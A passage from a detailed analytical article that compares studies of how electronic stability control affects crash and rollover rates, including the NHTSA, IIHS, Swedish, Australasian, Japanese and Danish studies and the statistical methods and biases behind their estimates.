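| Collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals | 46 / 69 | −36% (−95 to 5) | 56 / 37 | −6% (−60 to 29) |
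| All fatal crashes | 676 / 642 | 14% (0 to 26) | 583 / 261 | 28% (13 to 41) |

The most striking result is that LTVs with ESC had 8 fatal rollovers, when the control crashes suggest they would have had about 66 without it. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference. The pattern across types of crash and vehicle is also what we would expect from how ESC works.

The overall reduction is much smaller because ESC does little to prevent most fatal crashes. Run-off-road crashes made up 32% of the fatal crashes of cars without ESC, so preventing 36% of them lowers the total by about 11%. The apparent reduction in multi-vehicle crashes adds about 5 percentage points to that reduction, and the apparent increase in collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals subtracts about 2. The overall reduction for cars was therefore 14%, which was not statistically significant. For LTVs it was 28%,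 which was significant.

Dang drew no conclusion about crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and animals. The confidence bounds on the 36% increase for cars include no effect, and in police-reported crashes of all severities the same category fell by 26%. There is no obvious reason why ESC would cause either change. It can't help a driver who never sees the person, though it might help one who swerves to avoid them.

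NHTSA also used a lenient test of statistical significance. The chi-square statistic measures how far the four counts differ from those expected if ESC made no difference. The usual threshold is 3.84, which allows for an effect in either direction. NHTSA uses a one-sided test, with a threshold of 2.71, when it clearly expects a device to help or at worst do nothing. Fatal run-off-road crashes rose with ABS, which is a good reason to be wary of this practice.

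The choice of test makes little difference to the main findings on ESC. The chi-square values for run-off-road crashes were 8.62 for cars and 29.90 for LTVs, which pass either test. The 34% reduction in fatal multi-vehicle crashes for LTVs has a value of 3.64 and passes only the more lenient test. The 14% reduction in all fatal crashes for cars fails both.

### Police reports from seven states

Police reports gave Dang far more crashes, most of them not fatal. She had files from 28 states but could use only seven, because many of the others did not record vehicle identification numbers or had no recent data. States differ in which crashes the police must report, so on Farmer's advice she averaged the logarithms of the states' odds ratios instead of adding up the crash counts, and gave more weight to states with more crashes.

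| Police-reported crashes | Reduction for cars (90% bounds) | Reduction for LTVs (90% bounds) |
|---|---|---|
| All run-off-road crashes | 45% (32 to 55) | 72% (65 to 77) |
| Rollovers | 64% (50 to 75) | 85% (79 to 90) |
| Multi-vehicle crashes, driver at fault | 13% (7 to 18) | 16% (7 to 23) |
| All crashes | 8% (5 to 10) | 10% (6 to 14) |

Run-off-road crashes fell in every state, by 28% to 66% for cars and 63% to 81% for LTVs. This consistency is reassuring, but the states shared many of the same vehicle models, so a flaw in the choice of models could affect every state's result.

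California had the largest reduction for cars, and its data were the weakest. The state's files lacked vehicle identification numbers, so Dang could use only Mercedes-Benz vehicles. She treated all Mercedes-Benz cars from before 2000 as having no ESC, although some had it. Without California, the average reduction in run-off-road crashes for cars would be 39% instead of 45%.

The same data allow a check on driver selection. Dang counted some single-vehicle crashes separately, such as those involving a parked car or a falling object. ESC should prevent few of these, and for cars they rose by 2% relative to the control crashes. If cars with ESC had fewer run-off-road crashes because their drivers were more careful, we would expect those drivers to hit fewer parked cars too. But the results varied widely between states, and how carefully people drive in car parks may have little to do with how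 carefully they drive on country roads.

Dang also compared two kinds of ESC. Most of the General Motors cars had a simpler system that could brake only the front wheels, so it could correct oversteer but not understeer. In pooled data from six states, run-off-road crashes fell by 33% with the simpler system and by 48% with systems that could brake all four wheels, a statistically significant difference. We would expect more capable equipment to have a larger benefit if ESC caused the reduction, but the two systems were in different makes of car, with different drivers.

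The pattern was reversed for fatal crashes, which fell 61% with the simpler system and 39% with the other. The difference was not statistically significant, and cars with the simpler system had only 16 fatal run-off-road crashes.

### Redesigned models and older cars

A model that gains ESC often changes in other ways too. Dang compared identical models where possible, but many of her pairs were only similar. She compared the Volkswagen New Beetle with the sportier Turbo S, and the Infiniti QX4 with three newer Infiniti models that had no earlier version.

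Charles Farmer of IIHS, one of two outside reviewers of the draft, objected to including the Toyota 4Runner in the comparison. Toyota had redesigned it for 2003 and given it a higher static stability factor, so the new version should have rolled over less often even without ESC. Dang removed the 2003 and 2004 models and compared the 2001–2002 models with the 1999–2000 models.

The other reviewer was Claes Tingvall of the Swedish Road Administration. NHTSA arranged the review because it was using the draft to support its proposed ESC requirement. The review clearly improved the study, but it was not fully independent. NHTSA staff chose the reviewers, and the agency did not send them the revised version. Both men had already published favourable findings on ESC, Farmer from crash rates per registered vehicle and Tingvall from Swedish police records.

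Better crash protection may also explain part of the relative fall in fatal run-off-road crashes. FARS counts a crash no matter who died in it. When a car runs off the road, the person who dies is nearly always in that car, but in a control crash it may be someone in the other vehicle. If the newer models protected their occupants better, fatal run-off-road crashes would have fallen relative to control crashes even without ESC. This matters less for the police reports, which include many crashes in which nobody was hurt. Run-off-road crashes fell at least as much in those reports, so better crash protection is unlikely to be the main explanation.

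Tingvall was concerned about vehicle age because cars without ESC came from earlier model years, so many were older when they crashed. Older cars may have worn tyres or younger owners, either of which could lead to more run-off-road crashes.

Dang checked the results for fatal crashes with logistic regression, which estimates the effect of ESC while holding other recorded factors constant. She adjusted for the driver's sex, whether the driver was aged 16–24, night driving, rural roads, motorways and the group of models. The estimated reduction in fatal run-off-road crashes rose from 36% to 54% for cars and was almost unchanged for LTVs, at 68%. She concluded that the simpler calculation was not biased in favour of ESC.

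That is fair for the factors she included. But the change from 36% to 54% shows how much the estimate for cars depends on the method. Dang left out vehicle age because its effect was not statistically significant, but a real effect could easily go undetected in a sample of about 700 crashes.

A University of Michigan study by Paul Green and John Woodrooffe addressed vehicle age more directly. They used FARS data from 1995 to 2003, with multi-vehicle crashes as the control group. The Safety Record's *New Study Confirms Effectiveness of ESC* (2006) reports a 30% reduction in fatal single-vehicle crashes for cars and 49% for sport utility vehicles. When Green and Woodrooffe repeated the analysis using only vehicles no more than three years old when they crashed, the reductions grew slightly, to 35% for cars and almost 52% for sport utility vehicles. The reductions should have shrunk if older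 cars had created the apparent benefit.

This makes vehicle age an unlikely explanation, but the restriction introduces a smaller problem. A 1997 car was three years old or less only until about 2000, so the crashes of cars without ESC came from earlier years, on average, than the crashes of cars with it. Any general change in the mix of crashes over that time could affect the comparison.

Green and Woodrooffe found reductions in fatal rollovers of 40% for cars and 73% for sport utility vehicles, smaller than Dang's 70% and 88%. Their control group probably explains part of the difference, because it included multi-vehicle crashes, which ESC can also prevent. Dang's estimate for cars is also based on only 12 rollovers with ESC. Both studies support a large effect on rollovers, but its size for cars was still quite uncertain in 2007.

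In a separate sample of mostly non-fatal crashes, Green and Woodrooffe used vehicles hit from behind as the comparison group. Run-off-road crashes fell by 55% for cars and 70% for sport utility vehicles, close to Dang's results from the seven states.

Page and Cuny's French study shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of ESC from the effects of other changes in a new model. They compared the Renault Laguna 1, which had no ESC, with the Laguna 2, which had it as standard from January 2001. The Laguna 2 also had emergency brake assist, which helps drivers brake harder. To avoid crediting ESC with the effect of brake assist, they excluded every crash in which braking might have mattered, which cut the sample from 1,356 cars to 588.

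The Laguna 2 had 22 crashes of the type ESC might prevent and 71 control crashes, compared with 177 and 318 for the Laguna 1. Relative to control crashes, this is a 44% reduction in the type ESC might prevent. Page and Cuny called the reduction not statistically significant, but the confidence interval they printed does not match their counts. The counts give a 95% interval of about 7% to 67%.

The more informative estimate accounts for the age of the car, the year of the crash and several other factors. It was almost the same as the unadjusted one, at a 43% reduction, but the interval ran from a 75% reduction to a 30% increase. Nearly all the cars with ESC were new, so the data could not separate the effect of ESC from that of having a newer car.

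### Wet and icy roads in Sweden

Anders Lie, Tingvall and two colleagues tested whether ESC helps most on slippery roads, using Swedish police records of injury crashes from 2000 to 2002. They used rear-end collisions on dry roads as the control. According to Dang, they found that crashes other than rear-end collisions fell by 22% overall, 32% on wet roads and 38% on ice and snow. Since the overall figure is lower than the other two, the reduction on dry roads must have been below 22%.

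The estimates had margins of error of about 21 percentage points overall, 23 for wet roads and 26 for ice and snow. They are good evidence of some benefit on slippery roads, but the differences between road surfaces could easily be due to chance.

The same team repeated the study in 2006 with crashes from 1998 to 2004. Lie (2012), in *Managing Traffic Safety*, a doctoral thesis, gives the results with 95% confidence intervals:

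| Type of crash in Sweden | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All injury crashes except rear-end collisions | 17% | 7 to 25% |
| Serious and fatal crashes | 22% | 9 to 34% |
| Serious and fatal loss-of-control crashes on wet roads | 56% | 33 to 80% |
| Serious and fatal loss-of-control crashes on ice or snow | 49% | 19 to 79% |

The reductions are again largest where skids are most likely. Driver selection alone can't easily explain this pattern, because drivers with ESC would have to be especially careful on slippery roads. Some may be, since people who worry about winter driving may choose a car with ESC.

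The reduction was no larger on ice and snow than on wet roads, but the intervals are too wide to rank the two.

The team estimated that ESC on every car would have saved 80 to 100 lives a year in Sweden, which then had about 500 vehicle-related deaths annually. The estimate assumes that ESC would work as well for all drivers as it did for those who had it first.

Lie later examined individual fatal crashes involving modern cars and found that ESC reduced fatal loss-of-control crashes by 74%. The car had ESC in only nine of these crashes, which is too few for a precise estimate. Eight of the nine were crashes we would not expect ESC to prevent, because they involved an extremely slippery road, a loss of control that began beside the road, or extreme speeding.

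### From luxury cars to ordinary ones

Dang's results came mostly from expensive vehicles. In her 2004 sample, Mercedes-Benz and BMW accounted for 61% of the passenger cars, and Toyota and its luxury brand Lexus for 78% of the sport utility vehicles. The 2007 study added more models, but most were still luxury vehicles, and it included no pickups or minivans. Only about 10% of new vehicles sold in the United States in model year 2003 had ESC.

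It was therefore unclear how well the percentages would apply to a cheap small car with a young driver, who might skid more often and benefit more, or might drive too fast for ESC to help. Dang expected ESC to remain highly effective across the whole fleet, partly because European studies had covered a wider range of cars.

Scully and Newstead's Australasian study also included many more models. Its police reports, from five Australian states and New Zealand for 2001 to 2005, covered 7,699 crashed vehicles with ESC, from 90 models, and 203,186 without it. The control crashes were rear-end impacts. Single-vehicle crashes in which the driver was injured fell by 32% overall, by 27% for cars and by 68% for four-wheel drives. The effect on multi-vehicle crashes was unclear.

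The contrast between cars and taller vehicles is similar to the one in the United States, so it is not limited to the few models that Dang could use. Scully and Newstead compared vehicles of the same type and year of manufacture, instead of earlier and later versions of the same model. This largely removes the problem of comparing new cars with old ones, but it makes self-selection more of a concern, because buyers could choose between models with and without ESC in the same year. *Effectiveness of electronic stability control on single-vehicle accidents* (2015), a later Danish study, addressed this by adjusting for the driver's age, sex, experience, licence and seat belt use, but police records cannot show how cautious a driver was before buying the car.

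## Crash rates per registered vehicle

Researchers can take a car model that gained ESC but otherwise stayed the same, and divide each version's crashes by the number of registered cars of that version. This method doesn't require them to assume that ESC leaves some types of crash unaffected.

### Observed and expected crashes

Charles Farmer of IIHS used this design in studies published in 2004, 2006 and 2010. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Electronic Stability Control (ESC) systems can reduce the risk of fatal crashes* (2013) describes the calculation in the 2010 study. For each model, Farmer multiplied the crash rate of the version without ESC by the number of registrations of the version with ESC to get the number of crashes expected if ESC made no difference. He then divided total observed crashes by total expected crashes to get a risk ratio.

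Suppose one model without ESC had 40 single-vehicle crashes in 20,000 vehicle-years (a vehicle-year is one car registered for one year). The version with ESC was on the register for 30,000 vehicle-years, so we would expect 60 crashes. A second model had 90 crashes in 30,000 vehicle-years without ESC, and its version with ESC was on the register for 10,000, so we would expect 30. If the two versions with ESC had 54 crashes between them instead of 90, the risk ratio is 0.6 and the effectiveness is 40%. (These numbers are invented.)

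The main advantage of using crash rates per registered vehicle is that researchers can measure the effect of ESC on multi-vehicle crashes, which they can't do with an odds ratio that uses those crashes as the control. This mattered to Dang in 2004 because, in her data, cars without ESC had about 13 multi-vehicle crashes for every single-vehicle crash. A rise of less than 3% in multi-vehicle crashes would therefore have cancelled out a 35% fall in single-vehicle ones.

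The main disadvantage is that registration data do not include how far each car travelled. The table below compares the two designs on invented cases like those in the previous section, again assuming that ESC prevents 40% of target crashes.

| Case | Reduction measured with control crashes | Reduction measured per registered car |
|---|---|---|
| ESC also prevents 10% of control crashes | 33% | 40% |
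| Drivers with ESC drive 20% less | 40% | 52% |
| Drivers with ESC are 20% safer in every type of crash | 40% | 52% |
| Drivers with ESC have 20% fewer target crashes for other reasons | 52% | 52% |
| Drivers with ESC take risks that raise every type of crash by 10% | 40% | 34% |

In the last case, 34% is correct because the extra risk-taking is part of ESC's effect on the crash rate. Rates per registered car can therefore reflect a general decline in careful driving, which induced exposure misses. But they are more easily biased if people whose cars have ESC drive less or are generally more careful.

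### Adjusting for vehicle age

The cars with ESC in these comparisons are always newer than those without it, which was Tingvall's concern about Dang's study. People also usually drive newer cars farther each year, so the bias could overstate or understate ESC's effect. In the 2010 study, Farmer used at most the last four model years without ESC and the first four with it, which limits the age gap, and he adjusted his estimates for vehicle age.

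One such adjustment uses models that did not gain ESC in the same period. Suppose the newer cars of those models had 10% fewer crashes per registered car than the older ones, a ratio of 0.90. If the models that gained ESC had a ratio of 0.63, dividing by 0.90 gives 0.70, so the estimated reduction in crashes from ESC falls from 37% to 30%.

Dang used linear regression for her 2004 rates to estimate how the crash rate changes with each year of vehicle age and how much it differs between cars of the same age with and without ESC. This requires data on cars with and without ESC at similar ages. Page and Cuny's French data lacked this overlap, which is why their adjusted estimate was so imprecise.

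### Three Toyota models in Japan

Aga and Okada published the first study of this kind in 2003, using Japanese police records from 1994 to 2001 for three Toyota models. Per vehicle-year, cars with ESC had about 35% fewer single-car crashes and about 30% fewer head-on collisions with other cars. For more severe crashes, the reductions were about 50% and 40%, respectively.

A study that used all multi-vehicle crashes as its control could not have detected the fall in head-on collisions.

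Aga and Okada gave no confidence intervals. *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2024) lists their sample as 863 crashes in 390,000 vehicle-years with ESC and 2,058 in 980,000 without it. That is about 22 crashes per 10,000 vehicle-years with ESC and 21 without. The totals presumably include many other types of crash, since the rates for single-car and head-on crashes fell by about a third. If so, the overall crash rate hardly changed, although the counts are small enough to be consistent with anything from a 3% reduction to a 14% increase.

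In a follow-up, *Characteristics of Vehicle Stability Control's Effectiveness Derived from the Analysis of Traffic Accident Data Statistics*, Aga and Okada (2004) found that ESC had larger effects at higher speeds and on wet, snowy or icy roads. ESC also reduced impacts to the side or rear of the car more than impacts to the front, as we would expect if it stops cars from spinning. It had some effect when the driver had misjudged the situation or made a mistake with the controls, but little when the driver had failed to notice the hazard. It would be hard to explain this whole pattern by saying that owners of the newer cars drove less.

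A later Japanese survey reported a similar figure from national crash data. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *An evaluation of electronic stability control (ESC) and crash data* (2008) reports a reduction of about 36% in single-car and head-on crashes in which ESC was expected to help.

### Farmer's three studies

Farmer studied many more vehicle models and had far more data than Aga and Okada. The table gives his main results, with 95% confidence intervals for the 2004 study.

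| | 2004 | 2006 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 7 states, 2 years | 10 states, 3 years | not used |
| Fatal crashes, whole United States | 3 years | 4 years | 10 years |
| Reduction in all single-vehicle crashes | 41% (33 to 48) | 41% | – |
| Reduction in fatal single-vehicle crashes | 56% (39 to 68) | 56% | 49% |
| Reduction in fatal multi-vehicle crashes | 17% (not significant) | 32% | 20% |
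| Reduction in all fatal crashes | 34% (21 to 45) | 43% | 33% |

In the 2004 study, crashes of all types and severities fell by only 7% (3 to 10), and injury crashes fell by 9% (3 to 14). Almost all of the 7% reduction came from single-vehicle crashes, which made up about one in seven of all crashes.

IIHS described the comparison cars as physically identical apart from ESC, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *Electronic Stability Control Effectively Reduces Single-Vehicle Crash Risk* (2004). This is stricter than Dang's rule, which allowed redesigned models. But Farmer counted cars with optional ESC as cars without it, because very few buyers chose it. This should have little effect on the estimate. If one in twenty of those cars had ESC, a true reduction of 40% would appear as 39%.

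The 2006 study had 50% more data, enough for separate estimates by type of vehicle. Single-vehicle crashes fell by 49% for sport utility vehicles and 33% for cars, a statistically significant difference. Fatal single-vehicle crashes fell by 59% for sport utility vehicles and 53% for cars, but that difference was not statistically significant. Insurance-Canada.ca's *Electronic Stability Control Could Prevent Nearly One-Third Of All Fatal Crashes* adds that fatal single-vehicle rollovers fell by 80% for sport utility vehicles and 77% for cars.

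af Wåhlberg and Dorn treat the 2004 and 2006 studies as one entry, with 11,969 crashes of vehicles with ESC, 19,851 of vehicles without it, and 25 models. They give a reduction of only 2% for all crashes and 5% for injury crashes. The same entry gives 43% for fatal crashes, which is the 2006 figure, so the smaller reductions probably come from 2006 too. The effect on the total number of crashes was therefore less certain than the effect on single-vehicle crashes, which was 41% both times.

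Insurance claims showed a similar pattern. In an analysis by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, losses under collision cover, which pays for damage to the policyholder's own car, were about 15% lower with ESC. Claims for damage to other people's property and the frequency of injury claims hardly changed. If drivers with ESC had simply driven less, all three measures should have fallen.

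*Reductions in Crash Injury and Fatalities Due to Vehicle Stability Control Technology* (Bahouth, 2006) also found a 34% reduction in fatal crash involvement (26 to 40) for a subset of vehicles registered in the United States. The reduction in deaths among occupants of those vehicles was larger, at 54% (46 to 61), probably because ESC mainly prevents run-off-road crashes, which seldom kill anyone outside the car.

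### The lower estimate in 2010

By 2010 ESC had spread well beyond luxury cars. Farmer estimated that it reduced the rate of fatal crashes by 35% for sport utility vehicles and 30% for cars, a difference that was not statistically significant. He found no clear differences between carmakers. The estimate for full-size vans was only 2%, but there was too little data to conclude much about them.

The overall figure of 33% was about 10 percentage points lower than the 2006 figure. Anne McCartt of IIHS told CarAdvice, an Australian motoring site, that she could not be sure why. Sports and luxury cars got ESC first, and she suggested that people drive them faster and more aggressively than family cars. A larger share of their crashes would then begin with a skid, so ESC would prevent a larger percentage of them.

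This may be part of the answer, but the estimated reduction in fatal single-vehicle crashes fell only from 56% to 49%, while the reduction in fatal multi-vehicle crashes fell from 32% to 20%. About half of fatal crashes involve a single vehicle, so the multi-vehicle change accounts for more of the decline in the overall estimate. The 2004 study, which covered early models, had also found a 34% reduction in all fatal crashes. The 2006 estimate may have been too high by chance.

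In 2006, IIHS forecast that ESC on every vehicle could prevent as many as 10,000 of the 34,000 fatal crashes a year. That forecast relied on results from the early models, and the lower figure in the 2010 study gave reason to expect a smaller benefit in ordinary cars.

### Comparing the two designs

The next table compares Farmer's results with Dang's 2007 estimates, which used control crashes. The first figure in each pair is for cars. The second is for sport utility vehicles in Farmer's study and for LTVs in Dang's, nearly all of which were sport utility vehicles.

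| Type of crash | Dang, control crashes | Farmer, per registered vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Single-vehicle, police-reported | 26% / 48% | 33% / 49% (2006) |
| Single-vehicle, fatal | 36% / 63% | 53% / 59% (2006) |
| Multi-vehicle, fatal | 19% / 34% (driver at fault only) | 25% / 32–37% (2006) |
| All fatal crashes | 14% / 28% | 30% / 35% (2010) |

Results from both designs indicate that ESC reduces crashes, single-vehicle crashes most of all, and that it benefits sport utility vehicles more than cars. The two designs give close figures for police-reported single-vehicle crashes, especially for sport utility vehicles.

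The results for fatal multi-vehicle crashes look close too, but Dang's figures leave out drivers who were not at fault, whom she put in the control group. Most of her control crashes involved another vehicle, and adding those back gives a reduction of roughly 10% for cars and 14% for LTVs, less than half of what Farmer found in 2006. The reductions in all fatal crashes also differ widely for cars.

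Farmer's method, unlike Dang's, counts any change in control crashes as part of the effect of ESC. Dang's figures for all fatal crashes would match Farmer's if fatal control crashes per registered vehicle had been about 19% lower with ESC for cars and 10% lower for LTVs.

ESC itself is unlikely to have prevented that many multi-vehicle crashes, though it might sometimes help a driver who is not at fault to swerve out of the way. People with ESC may instead have driven fewer miles or driven more carefully. Dang's 2004 check gives this some support, since multi-vehicle crashes per registered car fell by a statistically significant or nearly significant amount even after she adjusted for age. But in Farmer's studies minor multi-vehicle crashes hardly fell, and lower mileage should have reduced them as much as fatal ones. Greater caution could still explain some of the drop in fatal crashes if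 careful drivers avoid high speeds and alcohol but have as many minor crashes as anyone else.

Chance may explain much of the remaining gap. Farmer's figure for all fatal crashes is just outside Dang's 90% bounds for cars and well inside them for sport utility vehicles. The two studies also covered different models and years.

### Errors that both designs share

af Wåhlberg and Dorn object that Farmer seems to assume cars with and without ESC are driven equally far. They also point out that comparing matched models does not remove self-selection, because the cars may be almost identical while the buyers differ. Some people may choose a model because it now has ESC, and they may be more careful than those who bought it the year before. This criticism applies to Dang's study as well.

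But self-selection could explain all of Farmer's 41% reduction only if the new buyers, for reasons unrelated to ESC, had 41% fewer single-vehicle crashes than people who bought nearly the same car a few years earlier. A difference that large is hard to believe, but a difference of 5 or 10% is plausible.

The agreement between the designs is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because Farmer and Dang both took their fatal crashes from FARS and relied heavily on the few makes that adopted ESC early. The data overlap so much that af Wåhlberg and Dorn left Farmer's studies out of their pooled estimates to avoid counting the same crashes twice.

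## The same estimates repeated after the mandates

Dang's 2007 results came mostly from luxury vehicles, so NHTSA repeated the calculation as cheaper models received ESC. Robert Sivinski's 2011 update for NHTSA and Kahane's *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control* (2014) kept Dang's method of comparing target crashes with control crashes in models that gained ESC. Kahane's figures replaced the two earlier sets.

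The table covers fatal first-event rollovers, which all three reports defined in nearly the same way. The 95% intervals for 2007 were calculated from Dang's counts and are wider than the 90% bounds she printed.

| Fatal first-event rollovers | Dang, 2007 | Sivinski, 2011 | Kahane, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: rollovers without / with ESC | 36 / 12 | 49 / 21 | 353 / 98 |
| Cars: reduction (95% interval) | 70% (40 to 85) | 56% (24 to 75) | 59.5% (49 to 68) |
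| LTVs: rollovers without / with ESC | 106 / 8 | 453 / 55 | 857 / 104 |
| LTVs: reduction (95% interval) | 88% (74 to 94) | 74% (65 to 81) | 74% (68 to 79) |

The estimates fell after 2007 and then changed little. They were still large in 2014, when the sample included ordinary cars and pickups. However, the three sets of estimates are not independent, because each update reused data from many of the earlier crashes.

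### Why the first estimates were higher

In a small sample, chance can push an estimate far above or below the truth, and people pay more attention to the high ones. Significance tests make this worse because, as Sivinski pointed out, only very large estimates reach statistical significance when the sample is small. To pass the usual two-sided test, the estimated reduction in car rollovers had to be about 43% in a sample the size of Dang's, but only about 17% in one the size of Kahane's. If ESC prevented 30% of these crashes, a study as small as Dang's could reach significance only by overestimating the effect.

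This explains only part of the decline. If the true reduction for cars were 60%, a study of Dang's size would pass more than four times in five, and the estimates that passed would average less than 65%. For LTVs, almost any sample would have passed. Dang's LTVs with ESC had 8 fatal rollovers, but a true reduction of 74% would have led to about 17. A count that low would occur by chance only a few times in a hundred, so the early LTVs probably differed from the later ones.

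Sivinski saw some signs of this. Newer LTV models tended to show smaller reductions than older ones, though the differences were not statistically significant. Later LTVs may have been more stable even without ESC, and his sample included more compact, car-like models. He also excluded pairs of merely similar vehicles, which Dang had allowed.

As a check, Sivinski moved the whole comparison back two years, so that neither group of vehicles had ESC. If ESC was the only important change, the risk ratio should have been close to 1. For several LTVs it was significantly below 1, even after he allowed for major redesigns. Target crashes had therefore been falling relative to control crashes before these vehicles got ESC. He found no obvious cause and suspected many small improvements in stability. He could not tell whether the trend had continued at the same pace, so he left his estimates unadjusted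 and warned that they might be too high.

This kind of bias matters much more for small effects than for large ones. Suppose other improvements cut target crashes by 10% between the version without ESC and the version with it. ESC itself would then account for a 71% reduction when the reported figure is 74%, but only a 7% reduction when the reported figure is 16%.

### Kahane's larger sample

Kahane studied fatal crashes from 1994 to 2011 involving 113 models, 59 of them cars. For each model he took up to three model years before the switch to ESC and up to three after it. Where necessary, he trimmed the years so that each model had roughly twice as many fatal crashes without ESC as with it.

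The trimming avoids a problem that affected the 2011 results. Sivinski had estimated that ESC reduced all fatal crashes by 23% for cars and 20% for LTVs, but by only 18% for the two together. Cars made up 12% of the control crashes among vehicles without ESC and 22% among vehicles with it, and they had more non-control crashes for every control crash than LTVs did. Combining the two types therefore understated the effect of ESC.

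Kahane also had to separate the effect of ESC from that of rollover curtains, which are airbags that cover the side windows when a vehicle rolls. Many LTVs received both at about the same time. If the curtains save everyone in a rollover, the crash does not appear in FARS, and a simple comparison would credit ESC with preventing it. For the rollover estimates, Kahane left out one car model and 19 LTV models that received both at once, and dropped some model years of 13 others.

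He kept these vehicles in the analysis of other crashes. Side airbags mainly help people sitting on the side that is hit. Such impacts made up about 12% of fatal crashes in each of the other groups, including the control group, so any lives the airbags saved would roughly cancel out.

| Type of fatal crash | Reduction for cars (95% interval) | Reduction for LTVs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-vehicle crashes other than first-event rollovers | 31% (22 to 39) | 46% (39 to 51) |
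| All single-vehicle crashes | 38% (30 to 45) | 56% (50 to 61) |
| Multi-vehicle crashes, driver at fault | 16% (4 to 26) | 16% (8 to 24) |

The 31% for cars replaced Sivinski's 2011 estimate that ESC reduced their fatal impacts with fixed objects by 47%, slightly more than the 45% for LTVs. Kahane called the 47% "implausibly high" and attributed it to a shortage of data. Rejecting a result because it doesn't match expectations is risky, but Kahane had about seven times as many crashes to test it with, in a slightly broader category. The new estimate was also within Sivinski's interval, which ran from 26% to 61%.

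More data also eased a worry from 2007, when cars with ESC seemed to have 36% more fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals. Kahane left out animals and found a 6% reduction for cars and an 11% increase for LTVs, neither of which was statistically significant.

The 16% reduction in multi-vehicle crashes was NHTSA's first statistically significant result for cars in this category of fatal crashes, but it is weaker evidence than the results for single-vehicle crashes. Sivinski had also analysed a national sample of police-reported crashes of all severities and found no reduction in at-fault multi-vehicle crashes. His interval excluded a reduction of more than about 10%. The two results may differ because fatal collisions begin with a skid more often than minor ones do, but a 10% bias like the one in the example above would also account for more than half of the 16% reduction.

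### Crashes from 2013 to 2015

Webb (2025), in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, used crashes that happened after the US rule covered all new light vehicles. Most of the vehicles she compared were built before then, because a car built under the rule has no counterpart without ESC. Crashes from years later than those she studied would have involved too few of these older vehicles. She included 122 models, including ordinary cars such as the Toyota Corolla, the Ford Focus and the Kia Rio.

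Webb's data came from the national sample of police-reported crashes that Sivinski had used for earlier years. Each vehicle in the sample is weighted by the number of vehicles it represents. In the weighted data, 1.21% of the crashed vehicles without ESC had a first-event rollover, compared with 0.51% of those with it, a 58% reduction. She then adjusted for travel speed and for whether the vehicle was a car or an LTV, which gave a risk ratio of 0.523, or a 47.7% reduction, with a 95% interval of 16% to 67%. The interval is wide because the sample contained only 217 rollovers.

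Her abstract also mistakenly gives a reduction of "51.6 percent". A second model gave an odds ratio of 0.516, so the odds of a rollover with ESC were 51.6% of the odds without it, a reduction of 48.4%. In Webb's example, a car travelling at 55 mph has rollover odds of 0.02524 without ESC and 0.01302 with it, which is 48.4% lower. The error is small only because the odds ratio is close to 0.5. With an odds ratio of 0.8, the same mistake would turn a 20% reduction into an 80% one.

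Webb preferred the risk ratio because it describes how a measure changes risk. But the risk she measured is the chance that a vehicle in a police-reported crash rolled over, not the chance that a vehicle on the road will. All other crashes are in effect her control group. ESC prevents some of those too, so her estimate of its effect is too low. The bias should be small, because other single-vehicle crashes, where ESC helps most, made up only 10% of the sample.

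Missing data are a larger concern. The regression dropped 12,969 of 25,504 sampled vehicles, mostly because the police had not recorded a travel speed. Webb saw no reason to think the gaps were not random. This is doubtful, since an officer can easily record zero for a car that was standing still but has to estimate the speed of one that left the road and rolled. But the gaps would seriously bias the comparison only if they depended on the combination of crash type and ESC. This could happen if officers were especially likely to leave the speed blank when an older car rolled over.

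Adjusting for speed can also hide a change in how people drive. If drivers with ESC were already slower and more careful, comparing vehicles at the same speed correctly removes some of their advantage. But if ESC makes people drive faster, the adjustment leaves out the added risk, which is part of ESC's real effect. In Webb's model, each extra mile per hour raises the risk of a rollover by about 4.5%. If ESC led people to drive 5 mph faster, their risk would rise by about 25%, and a 48% reduction at equal speeds would be a 35% reduction in practice.

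Her data show no sign of this. The reduction was larger before the adjustment than after it, so the vehicles with ESC were probably travelling more slowly when they crashed. ESC may be partly responsible for that too, if it prevented some of the faster crashes.

Adjusting for speed also makes it hard to tell whether ESC had become less effective. For earlier years, Sivinski found a 67% reduction in police-reported first-event rollovers, with an interval of 51% to 78%. He did not adjust for speed, and Webb's unadjusted estimate of 58% is within that interval.

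### Adjusting for drivers in Denmark

Webb tried adding the driver's age and sex to her model, but neither was statistically significant. In Denmark, Hels, Lyckegaard and Bernhoft (2013) studied 13,636 cars in injury crashes from 2004 to 2011 and found that both mattered a great deal. Their conference paper, written in Danish, is *Effekt af elektronisk stabilitetskontrol på personbilers eneuheld*.

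The cars with ESC had 172 single-vehicle crashes and 2,949 others, while those without it had 1,324 and 9,191. The odds ratio is 0.40, a 60% reduction. After the researchers adjusted for the driver, the car and the road, the reduction was 34% (interval 17% to 48%), about half the unadjusted figure. The later journal article, *Effectiveness of electronic stability control on single-vehicle accidents*, gives 31% (12% to 46%).

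The groups differed so much partly because the Danish team compared all cars with ESC to all cars without it, instead of comparing versions of the same model. Among drivers who crashed, the odds of a single-vehicle crash were more than twice as high for those with no more than two years' experience as for those with at least 11 years. Driving without a valid licence more than tripled the odds, and women's odds were 40% lower than men's.

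Hels and colleagues concluded that people in cars with ESC drove less riskily. This is probably part of the explanation, but the model also adjusted for the car's weight and year of registration. The odds of a single-vehicle crash fell by about 5% with each later year of registration, so some of the lost benefit may come from newer cars being safer in other ways.

The choice of control crashes made little difference. The main analysis used every crash that involved another party, including some that ESC might have prevented. When the researchers used only the 905 cars hit from behind, the reduction was 33% instead of 34%.

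### How the definition of a crash changes the percentage

The percentage of crashes that ESC prevents depends on how many crashes in the chosen category begin with a loss of control. Sivinski's results show how much this matters, since all the figures below come from the same list of vehicle models. (His summary swaps the figures for fatal single-vehicle crashes, and the table follows his detailed results.)

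| Type of crash | All severities, cars and LTVs | Fatal, cars | Fatal, LTVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 6% | 23% | 20% |
| All crashes except control crashes | 16% | 32% | 30% |
| All single-vehicle crashes | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Impacts with fixed objects | 58% | 47% | 45% |
| Side impacts with fixed objects | 71% | 65% | 65% |
| First-event rollovers | 67% | 56% | 74% |

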